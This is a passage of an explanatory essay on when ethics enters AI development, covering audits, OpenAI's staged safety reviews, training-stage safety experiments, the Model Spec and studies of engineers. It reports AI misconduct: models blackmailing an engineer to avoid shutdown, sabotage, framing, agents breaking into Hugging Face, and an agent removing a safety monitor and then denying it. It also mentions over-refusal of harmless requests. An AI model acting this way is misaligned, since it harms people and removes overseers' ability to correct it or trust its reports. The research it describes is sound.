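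New York City has done little to check whether companies comply with its law on hiring tools. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department that enforces the law. The department had received only two complaints in about two years. Staff on the city's helpline sent three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the wrong place. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

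An employer can be fined up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. A year of daily use without an audit could therefore cost $500 + 364 × $1,500, or $546,500. But if the department notices only one violation in 17, the average cost falls to about $32,000, and that figure applies only to employers it inspects. Enforcement that relies on complaints has the weakness Shavell identified in liability, because applicants who never receive a notice do not know they have anything to complain about.

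### Ethics as a service

New York's auditors check one measure of a tool that is already in use, and they have no say in its design. *Ethics as a service* (Morley, Elhalal and colleagues, 2021) lists other weaknesses of outside audits. Auditors often examine one part of a system instead of the whole, and trade secrets or data protection may keep them from seeing what they need. Relying on outside auditors can also lead a company's staff to stop thinking about ethics. Internal auditors have better access, but they have an interest in approving a product that makes their employer money.

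Morley and colleagues propose dividing the work, and borrow the idea from cloud computing. A business can rent finished software that it can barely alter, or rent bare computing equipment and build everything itself. It can also rent a platform, where the supplier maintains the foundations and the business builds its own product on them. They consider the first arrangement too rigid for ethics, because an outside body would dictate every rule without knowing the product. The second is too loose, because a company would write its own rules and then judge itself. Under ethics as a service, which resembles the platform, an independent board and the company divide the tasks:

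| Task | Independent board | Company's team |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical code | Writes it with the people affected, and revises it | Works out what each principle means for the product |
| Tools and methods | Evaluates them and approves a list | Chooses from the list and uses them |
| Reviews at three points | Sets the procedure | Carries them out, and publishes its decisions and reasons |
| Audit | Examines the company's conduct as well as the product | Gives access to documents, data and code |

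The first review checks whether the system is the right one to build, the second whether the team is building it properly, and the third whether it still works as it should once people are using it. At the screening firm, the board might require the team to justify its definition of fairness and offer a list of tests. The team would choose equal false negative rates, publish its reasons, and show the board its data. The board could then object before launch.

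This combines early involvement with some independence, but the board would partly be auditing its own work. If its list of approved tests omitted a good one, it would have difficulty noticing. Morley and colleagues also do not say who would pay the board, or what it could do if the company rejected its findings. They want a procedure for closing down a system that breaches the code, but a board that gets its authority from a contract may lose that contract if it uses the authority.

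Digital Catapult, a British organisation that supports technology firms, was piloting part of the idea with start-ups, using a set of questions, consultations and an independent board. Three of the authors had worked there and another, Luciano Floridi, chaired the board. The authors wrote that nobody yet knew whether the full arrangement would work in practice.

### Safety cases at OpenAI

The companies that build the most powerful AI models mostly review themselves. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI tightened its requirements for training, testing and releasing models, and published them on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company divides a model's life into three stages: research, use by its own staff, and public release. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026).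 The reviewers consider both the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI says it will stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short.

The review before staff use matters most for the dispute over timing. Until then, OpenAI trains and tests a model in isolation from the internet. Once employees use it for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code, which OpenAI describes as a large change in risk. A regulator or auditor who first saw the model at public release would miss that change.

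OpenAI also wants to base its decisions on safety cases, which are common in aviation and nuclear power. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular activity is safe enough. For a training run, the main claim might be that the model cannot do serious harm outside its test environment. The company would support this with several smaller claims:

- The model has no route to the internet. The evidence would be tests in which OpenAI's strongest models try to find one.
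- If the model finds a route anyway, monitoring software will detect it. The evidence would be how quickly the software caught earlier attempts.
- Staff can stop the model before it does much damage. The evidence would be timed drills.

A reviewer can challenge any of these, for example by pointing out that tests by today's strongest model reveal little about a stronger one. A safety case also requires the company to show that the training is safe, so a critic does not have to prove it dangerous. But the company writes the argument and selects the evidence, and the case will omit any danger that nobody has thought of. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

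Most of the reviewers are insiders. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders may check decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Under an earlier version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, management could reject the group's recommendations. OpenAI announced a rewrite of its safety rules in August 2026. These reviews can stop a model if managers accept the result, but they lack the independence that makes outside reviews valuable.

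Outside organisations test OpenAI's most capable models before public release. In November the company announced a pilot that gives four research groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, earlier access to examine its models, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on working in a secure space at the company, talking to employees, settling disputes, declaring conflicts of interest and publishing results. Several of these rules resemble the safeguards that the Munich and Utrecht researchers suggested for embedded ethicists. Because the assessors work inside the company, they should see more than an ordinary auditor, but they need OpenAI's consent to be there.

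### The White House auditor commitments

Other companies have now promised to bring in outsiders. In September 2026, several AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House that contained four commitments but no deadlines. On 3 December, members of the Trump administration's AI task force met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX to set deadlines. All six agreed that by 31 December they would form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of their models, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. By the same date, they will announce how they plan to introduce internal controls, including some to stop models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly.

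The companies have until 31 January 2027 to settle minimum standards for those controls. The auditors will therefore start a month before the standards are due, and may have little to audit against until then. They could use that month to comment on the standards while the companies are still writing them. Each company will also "aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet by 31 January to review whether it is keeping to the accord.

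Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are voluntary and that no date is set for the auditors to finish. Each company will choose and presumably pay its own auditor. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but those auditors work to detailed professional standards and can lose their licences. AI auditing has little of this so far. OpenAI has supported two California bills that would help, one on independent safety assessments and the other on standards for AI auditors.

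The commitments published on 3 December let auditors report a serious problem to the company, and perhaps to its board, but give them no power to delay a release.

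## Shaping values during model training or adding safeguards later

If an outside auditor finds a fault in a language model, the developer's remedies depend on where the fault came from. Some behaviour comes from the text the model first learned from, and some from later training. Separate software can also block certain answers. When to address ethics in a language model is therefore partly a technical question, which researchers can test by training several copies of the model and changing one stage.

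### Pretraining, post-training and filters

Pretraining comes first and usually takes most of the computing power. The developer runs a vast amount of text through the model, which learns to predict each next token, a word or part of a word. Training lowers this quantity:

loss = −log P(next token | the text so far)

During pretraining, the loss is low when the model assigns a high probability to the actual next token, whether the text is cruel or kind. Developers therefore influence values at this stage mainly by choosing the training text. The resulting base model can continue a document but does not yet behave like an assistant.

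Post-training turns a pretrained language model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on examples of good conversations. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and the developer rewards the better ones.

The last option is to leave the model unchanged and put safeguards around it. Filters check what users ask and what the model answers, and block some of both. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also counts monitoring and enforcing the company's usage policies among these safeguards.

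| | What it can change | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | What the model knows and how it expects an AI to behave | Mistakes are expensive to correct, and removing text can remove useful knowledge |
| Post-training | How the model answers and what it refuses | Good behaviour may not carry over to unfamiliar situations, and harmful knowledge may remain |
| Filters | Which requests and answers get through | The model itself is the same, and the filter has to recognise the problem |

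Suppose again that 160 of the 8,000 explanations the screening firm's language model writes each month are misleading. A filter that catches 90 per cent of those leaves 16. If it also blocks 1 per cent of the accurate explanations, another 78 people get no explanation until someone writes one by hand. The firm can adjust the filter in an afternoon, but the model will still write 160 misleading explanations a month.

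Developers can address ethics at more than one stage. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers removed sexual content and sensitive personal data from the pretraining text. They then trained a second copy of the model on safety and combined its abilities with those of the main one.

### Cleaning and rewriting the text

The case for starting with pretraining is that it is hard to remove what a model has learned. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) argue that post-training mostly hides unsafe patterns, which a determined user can bring out again. They cite an experiment by Korbak and colleagues (2023), who used human preference scores to guide pretraining. In models with around 100 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), this reduced toxic language more than fine-tuning did.

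Maini's group built a model with 1.7 billion parameters and changed its pretraining text in several ways:

- **Filtering.** GPT-4 labelled 10,000 examples, which the group used to train a program that scores text for harm.
- **Rewriting.** A language model turned harmful pages into explanations of the harm, producing about 100 billion tokens.
- **Refusals.** Conversations made from the worst pages showed an assistant declining a request and saying why.
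- **Moral education.** The group turned those conversations into articles like ones a student might find online.
- **Tags.** A marker in the text identified potentially harmful passages. When the finished model writes an answer, a search procedure steers it away from wording likely to produce the marker.

The attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain a harmful answer, fell from 38.8 to 8.4 per cent. The model did as well as before on standard language tests but refused some harmless requests. The tags also affect how the finished model chooses its words, so the approach combines early and late measures. The best evidence about timing concerns the tags alone. Maini and colleagues found that when developers introduce them only in fine-tuning, the protection breaks down after further training on harmless data.

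*A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) warns that filtering with lists of banned websites and keywords may throw out a large amount of usable text. Rewriting is meant to avoid that, but it also loses details. In one of the Maini group's examples, a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, becomes a conversation between a parent and a child. The excerpt they print explains that lynching was cruel and connected to racism, but it leaves out the city, the year and the fact that people bought such postcards as souvenirs.

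A model trained only on safe text may still give unsafe answers. It might learn from two accurate pages that a drug relieves pain and that a larger dose works faster, then recommend a dangerous dose. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) tested adding comments throughout the pretraining text on what is safe and unsafe. Models with 1.7 billion parameters trained this way were better at classifying text as safe or unsafe than models that had only post-training. In a separate medical test, the comments stopped a model from acting on unsafe conclusions it had drawn from safe data, while filtering and rewriting alone did not. The medical result matters more because a model can classify an answer as dangerous and still give it.

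### Stories about AI

Pretraining text also contains a great deal about AI, from research papers on deceptive systems to films about murderous computers. A model that learns from this text how AIs behave may behave that way when someone addresses it as an AI.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. Each was trained on 500 billion tokens of general text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text in a final phase called midtraining. One version used ordinary text. For another, the researchers replaced about 9 per cent of the text to remove most discussion of AI. The other two used ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AIs behaved badly in one version and well in the other.

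The models then answered 4,174 questions with two options each. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, and the researchers used the other 1,503 to test whether the effect would spread to situations the documents didn't cover.

| Pretraining text | Bad choices, situations covered by the documents | Bad choices, other situations |
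|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The results in the first column make the method look better than it is, because the model had practised on thousands of documents about each situation, but the drop from 40 to 6 per cent in the second column is hard to explain that way. The effect of removing bad examples did not spread to the other situations.

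All four versions then went through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had learned from good examples made the bad choice 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the ordinary one. This gap is weaker evidence than it looks that post-training can't replace early work, because the safety examples in post-training were mostly about users with harmful requests, whereas the questions were about AIs that deceive people or seek power. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that this mismatch complicates the comparison. A fairer test would give the good examples to one model in pretraining and to another in post-training.

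Two other results suggest that earlier is not always better. After post-training, the model that had learned from bad examples behaved better than the ordinary one, possibly because later training can correct a behaviour more easily when the model has already learned to represent it clearly. The researchers also got most of the benefit by adding good examples only in midtraining, the last tenth of the base model's training, so a developer could improve an existing base model without starting again. General ability fell by at most 4 percentage points on average across seven tests.

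All these models are small by current standards, and choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well through a long task.

### Training on reasons

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has run similar experiments with larger models and more realistic tests. In 2025 it reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in invented dilemmas. In one, the company emails a model is working with reveal that the engineer about to shut it down is having an affair, which the model could use to blackmail him.

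In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would stop this. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. They tried the obvious approach of training it on similar dilemmas in which the assistant does the right thing. They also tried versions in which the assistant explains its ethical reasoning, and conversations in which a user facing a dilemma asks the assistant for advice.

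| Training examples | Size | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, right action | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, right action with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on examples of the right action had little effect unless the assistant also explained the action. Training on the advice conversations was far more efficient, even though they differed most from the tests. The quality of the answers was crucial, since misbehaviour rose to 19 per cent when the researchers skipped the step in which a model rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's principles.

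More seriously, training on cases like the test improved the test score but not the results of separate automated audits covering other kinds of misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained partly this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who trains this way can remove a warning sign without fixing most of the problem, much as a firm could tune its hiring model to pass New York's audit and still treat older applicants unfairly.

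Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, and on stories about AIs that follow it. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although hardly any of the material resembled the test. In a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning. "Model Spec Midtraining", a related Anthropic experiment listed on the company's *Alignment Science Blog* in the same month, used a similar idea to make later training generalise better.

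Anthropic added these documents after pretraining, although they resemble pretraining text, and the advice conversations are part of ordinary post-training. The study therefore provides more evidence about what to teach a model than about when to teach it.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". He added that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also listed recent misconduct by Claude and other systems, including hacking directed at real people and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

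The two accounts are compatible. The May study found that some training carried over and some did not, and its researchers warned that their methods might weaken as models became more capable. Lindsey was describing a company's wider experience, including with newer models, so his judgement is probably the better guide to what developers can expect now. But his account is a summary rather than an experiment, and his team has an interest in stressing problems that its research could help solve. He adds that the recent model Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. That will make it harder to tell whether a model has learned a principle or only how to pass the tests.

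Late training can be very effective against a fault that people already know how to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise post-training methods for ten faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods reduced all ten and also worked in separate audits and on larger models. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. A training run took about half an hour on one chip, whereas each of the Tice group's pretraining runs took about 20,000 chip-hours. Because late training takes so little compute, a developer can wait for evidence of a fault before fixing it. Collingridge's concern remains, since there may be an important fault that nobody has yet thought to measure.

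### How a written principle enters training

A model's constitution is a version of the guidelines that governments write for companies, but it covers a model's behaviour. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, first published in 2024. OpenAI wrote it mainly for people, so that staff and outsiders can agree on what the model should do and notice when it does something else. The document does not change the model until someone turns it into training examples, rewards and tests.

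Anthropic's recipe for the advice conversations shows one way to do this. Applied to a principle of honesty, it might go as follows:

1. Researchers take the section of the constitution on honesty.
2. A model invents a situation in which the principle matters. For example, a recruiter wants help writing a rejection letter that hides the real reason.
3. The model drafts the recruiter's message, then reviews and improves it.
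4. It writes a reply, with temporary instructions to follow the constitution.
5. It compares the whole conversation with the section on honesty and rewrites the reply to fit.
6. Researchers train the new model on the finished conversation.

Turning a principle such as honesty into training involves many judgements. An honest reply to a recruiter could refuse to help, suggest a kinder true reason, or explain what the law requires, and whoever writes the instructions influences which of these counts as a good reply.

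The Model Spec contains hard rules, which nobody outside OpenAI can override, and defaults, which developers and users can change. A "chain of command" settles conflicts by putting OpenAI's rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. A user can therefore ask for an insulting joke about himself but not for help making a bomb.

In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) reorganised the document around five values, so that models could use good judgement where their instructions ran out. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises them:

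- **Faithfulness to human intent**, which OpenAI calls the foundation, means understanding what people are trying to do and helping them do it.
- **Harm minimisation** means keeping within firm safety limits and considering the foreseeable results of an action.
- **Honesty and transparency** covers what the model knows, what it has done and how sure it is.
- **Human agency** means helping people understand, choose and act for themselves.
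- **Care** means attending to the people affected and following social and professional norms.

OpenAI also dropped most of its rules on style. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thought the new Model Spec was close to the old one in substance. He welcomed a new section instructing the model to support human oversight and correction, but objected that many of the new examples had obvious answers and so helped little with hard cases. He also saw a growing contrast with Anthropic, since OpenAI still relies on rules of action while Claude's constitution emphasises character. If explanations carry over better than bare examples, as Anthropic's experiments suggest, values with reasons attached should be more useful in training than a list of rules. Nobody has yet published a direct comparison of the two documents.

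OpenAI measures how well its models follow the Spec with a set of test scenarios. Using a version from before the October changes, it found compliance of 72 per cent for GPT-4o, 80 per cent for o3, 89 per cent for GPT-5 Thinking and 87 per cent for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. The scores improved partly because the older models had been trained on older rules. OpenAI says a gap remains because training lags behind changes to the document, sometimes accidentally reinforces the opposite behaviour, and can't cover every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons.

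The October version has the same gap. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admitted its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec and was testing new ways to teach the values. A week earlier, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it, even though the Spec already included honesty.

### Who chooses the values

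People who want ethics built in early may be claiming that a technical change works better at an earlier stage of training, or that ethicists or the people a system affects should join the work sooner. They sometimes cite research on pretraining, but the experiments above address only the first claim, and the evidence for it is mixed.

Maini's group intervened at the earliest possible stage, but GPT-4 labelled the examples of harm and another language model wrote the moral lessons, following the researchers' instructions. In the Tice experiment, language models wrote the questions and the millions of documents about good and bad AI. Neither result depended on an ethicist or member of the public seeing the material. Both studies show that a developer can instil chosen behaviour early, but this ability is equally useful to a developer who chooses badly.

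Outsiders can also contribute at a late stage. About 1,000 people reviewed the models' behaviour and OpenAI's proposed rules before an earlier revision of the Model Spec, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails*. They did not represent the public, but their comments led to some changes. OpenAI asked for public criticism of the October version after publishing it. Because the company usually writes the Spec for behaviour it hopes to achieve within three months, people can still comment on a published version before OpenAI trains its models to follow it.

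If later training can't easily reverse the effects of pretraining text, then the people who choose that text have lasting influence, and leaving others out of the choice does more damage. This is a reasonable argument for early participation, but it also needs the moral premise that people should have a say in systems that affect them, which can't be established by measuring a model's misbehaviour. Early participation also faces Collingridge's dilemma, because a group consulted before pretraining has no model to try out.

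If a firm builds a hiring tool on an OpenAI model, the firm is the developer in the chain of command and the recruiter is the user. A rejected applicant gives the model no instructions, and depends on how OpenAI and the firm interpret "harm" and "care". The firm could ask applicants what those words should mean before training its own model, or while writing a filter for someone else's.

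## Whether codes, reminders and instructions change what engineers build

A company can train a language model on a written principle and then measure whether the model's behaviour changes. Engineers have had written principles for much longer, but researchers have done much less to measure their effects. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional computing society, adopted a code of ethics in 1972 and calls it a basis for ethical decisions, but nobody seems to have tested whether it works that way until 2018.

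Some tests since then have come closer to a working system than others. Researchers have asked programmers what they would do, listened to engineers plan a project, and examined models that engineers built under different conditions.

### The ACM code

For *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) first interviewed software researchers about ethical decisions they had made. They concluded that people might not remember such decisions, or might not want to discuss them face to face, so they took dilemmas from a question-and-answer website for programmers, where they found 82 usable posts. They adapted others from a 1998 experiment on business students.

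The final questionnaire had 11 scenarios. In one, a developer who needs more time can either copy company data to a personal hard drive and work at home, or stay late at the office. Another resembles the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars pollute less whenever it detected an emissions test.

Sixty-three students and 105 professionals imagined joining a company as its lead developer. About half of them, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The rest read that it was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text. For each scenario, everyone chose one of two actions or said they were unsure.

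McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of the code in any scenario, among either students or professionals. The 1998 experiment had found none either, although several studies in other fields had found that people make fewer unethical choices when they have a code.

The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect. With 49 professionals in one group and 56 in the other, the smallest difference that the study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting in a single scenario was about

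2.8 × √(0.25 × (1/49 + 1/56)) = 0.27

or 27 percentage points. The 0.25 is the variance of a choice on which people split evenly, and 2.8 is the usual multiplier for a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. For the students, the figure is 35 points. If the code had changed the choice of one professional in ten, the experiment would probably have missed it.

The largest gap among the professionals was in a scenario about intellectual property, where 71 per cent of those who saw the code chose the first of the two actions, against 50 per cent of those who did not. In a single scenario, a gap that size would occur by chance about one time in forty. Across 11 scenarios, at least one such gap would occur by chance about a quarter of the time, so the researchers were right to correct for the number of tests. Some scenarios also left little room for improvement. In the hard drive scenario, 32 of the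 34 students who did not see the code chose to stay late.

Both groups heard that their company took ethics seriously, so the comparison shows only what the text of the code adds to that general statement. Adopting a code might have more effect at a company that never mentions ethics, but the experiment didn't test this.

Even a clear result would have been weak evidence about software, because participants only reported what they thought they would do. Turning down a manager has no consequences in a questionnaire, which probably makes people look more principled than they are at work. But the questionnaire could also hide a benefit of the code, because participants had no actual manager to refuse. McNamara and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that a code gives employees a reason to refuse an unethical task. An engineer at the screening firm might use the ACM code that way if a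 customer asked for a model that avoided older applicants.

One unplanned finding was more encouraging. Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, and none of them would have written the software that cheats the test. Students who did not mention the scandal were more willing to write it. The researchers suggest that well-known failures may influence developers more than a code does. However, they did not randomly assign students to learn about the scandal, and students who follow such news may be more cautious anyway.

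### Telling programmers they are responsible

Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger-Schons (2024), in *‘It wasn’t me’*, tested a more direct message in an experiment with 263 programmers in the United States. Each programmer received one of two short texts at random. One argued that a programmer's job is ethical as well as technical, and that programmers share responsibility for making AI fair to marginalised groups. The other argued that individuals have little influence over where technology goes. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with nine statements, such as "I will take corrective action to prevent further harm to marginalized groups."

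The researchers call this intention to correct bias "moral imagination". It averaged 5.36 among programmers who read the first text and 4.72 among those who read the second. Nearly all the difference came from people who were more comfortable with inequality between social groups. They averaged 5.02 after the first text and 3.71 after the second, while the other participants averaged 5.70 and 5.61.

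This result may not contradict the ACM experiment, because the two studies made different comparisons. The ACM control group read that ethics mattered, whereas the comparison group here read that programmers could do little about bias. Román Almánzar and colleagues had no group that read a neutral text, so the first text may have raised people's intentions or the second may have lowered them. If the difference came mostly from the second text, managers would gain more by no longer telling engineers that bias is inevitable than by lecturing them on responsibility.

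People who have just read that good programmers correct bias can also guess which answer the researchers want. As in the ACM experiment, the participants did not write any code.

### Reading a datasheet

A well-meaning engineer can still miss a problem. Datasheets for datasets are supposed to help. A datasheet is a standard document that explains why and how someone collected a dataset, what it contains and what people should use it for.

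Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, asked 23 machine-learning engineers to plan a questionable project in which a jewellery chain would use face recognition to identify repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour in its shops. The engineers received 171 sample photographs, of which about 71 per cent showed men and 89 per cent showed people who appeared to be white. Eleven of the engineers, chosen at random, also received a datasheet. They all had about 25 minutes and thought aloud as they worked. Boyd then interviewed everyone, leaving the direct question about ethics until last.

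| When the engineer first raised an ethical problem | With a datasheet | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| While working, without a prompt | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the question about ethics | 1 | 3 |
| In answer to the question about ethics | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

These numbers are only suggestive, because even if datasheets had no effect, random assignment would produce a gap at least this large in their favour about 15 per cent of the time. Boyd's recordings are more persuasive, because four of the seven engineers first raised a problem while reading the datasheet. Another engineer joked that much of the document was irrelevant, but said "Alright, now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable" after reading that nobody had analysed how the data's use might affect the people in the photographs. The one person who never raised a problem had a datasheet but did not open it.

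By the end of the interview, every engineer without a datasheet had named a problem. They already knew about bias and privacy, but most had not applied that knowledge to the task until somebody asked. Boyd therefore suggests that companies simply ask, preferably at irregular intervals, because people who see the same question on every form get used to answering no.

Reminders could also come from software. *JupyterLab in Retrograde*, by Harrison, Bryson and colleagues, describes a tool that analyses a data scientist's code as they write it. The tool displays a notice when the code uses a protected characteristic, such as race, or a variable that may stand in for one. At the screening firm, the notice might appear when an engineer adds employment gaps to the model, long before an audit would find them.

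Boyd filled in the datasheet herself, and it was unusually candid in acknowledging that the people in the data were mostly male and white. A company selling a dataset might leave that out. The sessions also took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when engineers in both groups may have been more alert than usual to race and policing. That could have made the datasheet seem less useful than it would at other times.

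Engineers who noticed the same problem disagreed about how to fix it. Some wanted equal numbers of photographs from each group, while others wanted the photographs to match the shops' customers or the whole American population. Two considered digitally darkening pictures of light-skinned people, although one of them decided it was probably a bad idea. Four engineers, all of whom had a datasheet, considered replacing the dataset. Replacing it would have changed the product, but the sessions ended before anyone built anything.

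### Four hundred engineers and one assignment

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, collected finished models from about 400 engineers, who each built one to predict people's maths test scores from the kind of information found in a job application. Most of the engineers were taking an intensive machine-learning course at a university, where the task was graded homework, and 60 were freelancers. Each model predicted scores for 20,000 people whose real scores the researchers knew, which produced 8.2 million predictions in total. The researchers also entered some candidates twice, changing only their gender, to see whether the predictions differed.

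According to the experiment's public registration, *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill and Dell'Acqua, 2019), one group had training data from a representative sample. The others had a "dataset of convenience", which was biased against women because it favoured people who fit the stereotype of who is good at maths.

| Training data | Extra help | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Biased | None | The baseline for the other groups |
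| Representative | None | Less bias, and more hours of work |
| Biased | A reminder that the data might be biased | Better accuracy, but little change in bias |
| Biased | The reminder and technical advice | Less bias among engineers who understood the advice, but most did not follow it |

The training data caused most of the bias in the predictions. Engineers with representative data also worked longer and responded more strongly to rewards for accuracy, and this extra effort accounted for a third of the benefit. The researchers think engineers are more willing to work an additional hour when the data are good because that hour achieves more.

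It may seem odd that a reminder about bias made the models more accurate without making them much less biased. Statisticians split the average squared error of a set of predictions into two parts:

average squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the predictions are from the truth on average, and variance is how widely they scatter. Suppose a woman's real score is 260, and three engineers' models predict 230, 250 and 270. The average prediction is 250, so the bias is –10, and the average squared error is 367. Three engineers who had read the reminder might check their work more carefully and get 245, 250 and 255. Their average squared error falls to 117, but their models still underrate her by 10 points on average, so a manager who looked only at accuracy would wrongly think the reminder had solved the problem.

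The technical advice was a short, jargon-free paper on how to correct for an unrepresentative sample. One common correction gives more weight to groups that are underrepresented in the sample. Engineers who understood the paper reduced bias, but most did not understand it, and their models were worse than those of engineers who had only the reminder. The registration had noted that programmers might misunderstand new techniques, ignore them or apply them wrongly.

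The success of the engineers who understood the advice is weaker evidence than the comparisons between groups. The researchers assigned the advice at random, but the engineers who understood it may have been better at the task to begin with. A company that wants its staff to use such a technique should probably teach it and check the code afterwards, since handing out a paper can leave the company worse off than sending a one-line reminder.

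Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities or engineers with low scores on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased code. This is a reason to be cautious about trying to improve models by improving programmers' attitudes, though implicit bias differs from a stated intention to correct bias. Mixed teams did help accuracy, because men's models tended to make the same errors as other men's, and averaging a man's predictions with a woman's gave a more accurate result.

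The task resembled hiring, but everyone in the data had an objective test score, so a better sample could correct the bias. A better sample would not remove prejudice from the managers' ratings that the screening firm relies on. The engineers also had an incentive to reduce bias, because their grades and prizes depended on accuracy across a representative population. If the firm's customer judges the model by how well it matches managers' ratings, a fairer model could look less accurate.

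The engineers also had no say in which data they received. In a company, someone may choose the data before most of the engineers join the project, so a code or reminder given only to engineers can fail to affect the choice of data, which mattered most in this experiment.

### Model cards and datasheets at work

Outside experiments, researchers can look for evidence of ethical work in what developers write, such as model cards, the short documents that set out a model's purpose and limits. *Ethics by Configuration* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study of model cards and similar files that mentioned ethics, drawn from Hugging Face and from GitHub, a website where developers share code. When they discussed ethics, developers mostly described problems or ruled out certain uses, and their advice on reducing harm was often too vague to act on.

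Ruling out a use takes a developer very little effort. The screening firm could write in its model card that nobody should use the scores to decide redundancies, and leave the model unchanged. An honest customer would benefit from the warning, but a researcher who counted such statements couldn't tell from them whether the firm had changed the design, only what it had thought about.

Writing a useful document is also harder than reading one. *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* reports on interviews with 14 practitioners at a large technology company, who answered questions from the datasheet template. According to Gao and colleagues, practitioners struggled to connect the questions with ethical consequences and to address the needs of the data's future users. Boyd, by contrast, had planted the problems in her project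 and knew what a reader needed to see. An engineer who doesn't notice that most of the faces are white won't record it in the datasheet, so the next engineer won't learn it there.

### Instructions to coding agents

Programmers increasingly hand work to AI coding agents and use configuration files to tell the agents how to behave. Most of these files are ordinary text, so a developer can give a principle directly to the system that writes the code.

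Gao and colleagues collected 40,079 configuration files from 8,893 public GitHub projects up to August 2026. They used two language models to find passages that matched any of the Australian government's eight AI ethics principles, and found such passages in 39.4 per cent of files and 61.5 per cent of projects. People who checked the results found that about 15 per cent of the flagged files did not match any principle, and that the models had missed about 11 per cent of the files that did. Correcting for both errors gives about 38 per cent of files.

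| Principle | Share of files | A typical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 20.6% | Get a person's approval before deleting or publishing anything |
| Transparency and explainability | 16.0% | Report failures, and do not describe untested code as working |
| Privacy and security | 15.1% | Keep passwords out of shared code |
| Reliability and safety | 14.4% | Do not weaken a test to make the code pass |
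| Fairness | 5.6% | Make the text translatable and usable with a screen reader |
| Contestability | 1.2% | Let people reject or undo the agent's changes |
| Human-centred values | 1.2% | Accept a user's decision to skip a step |
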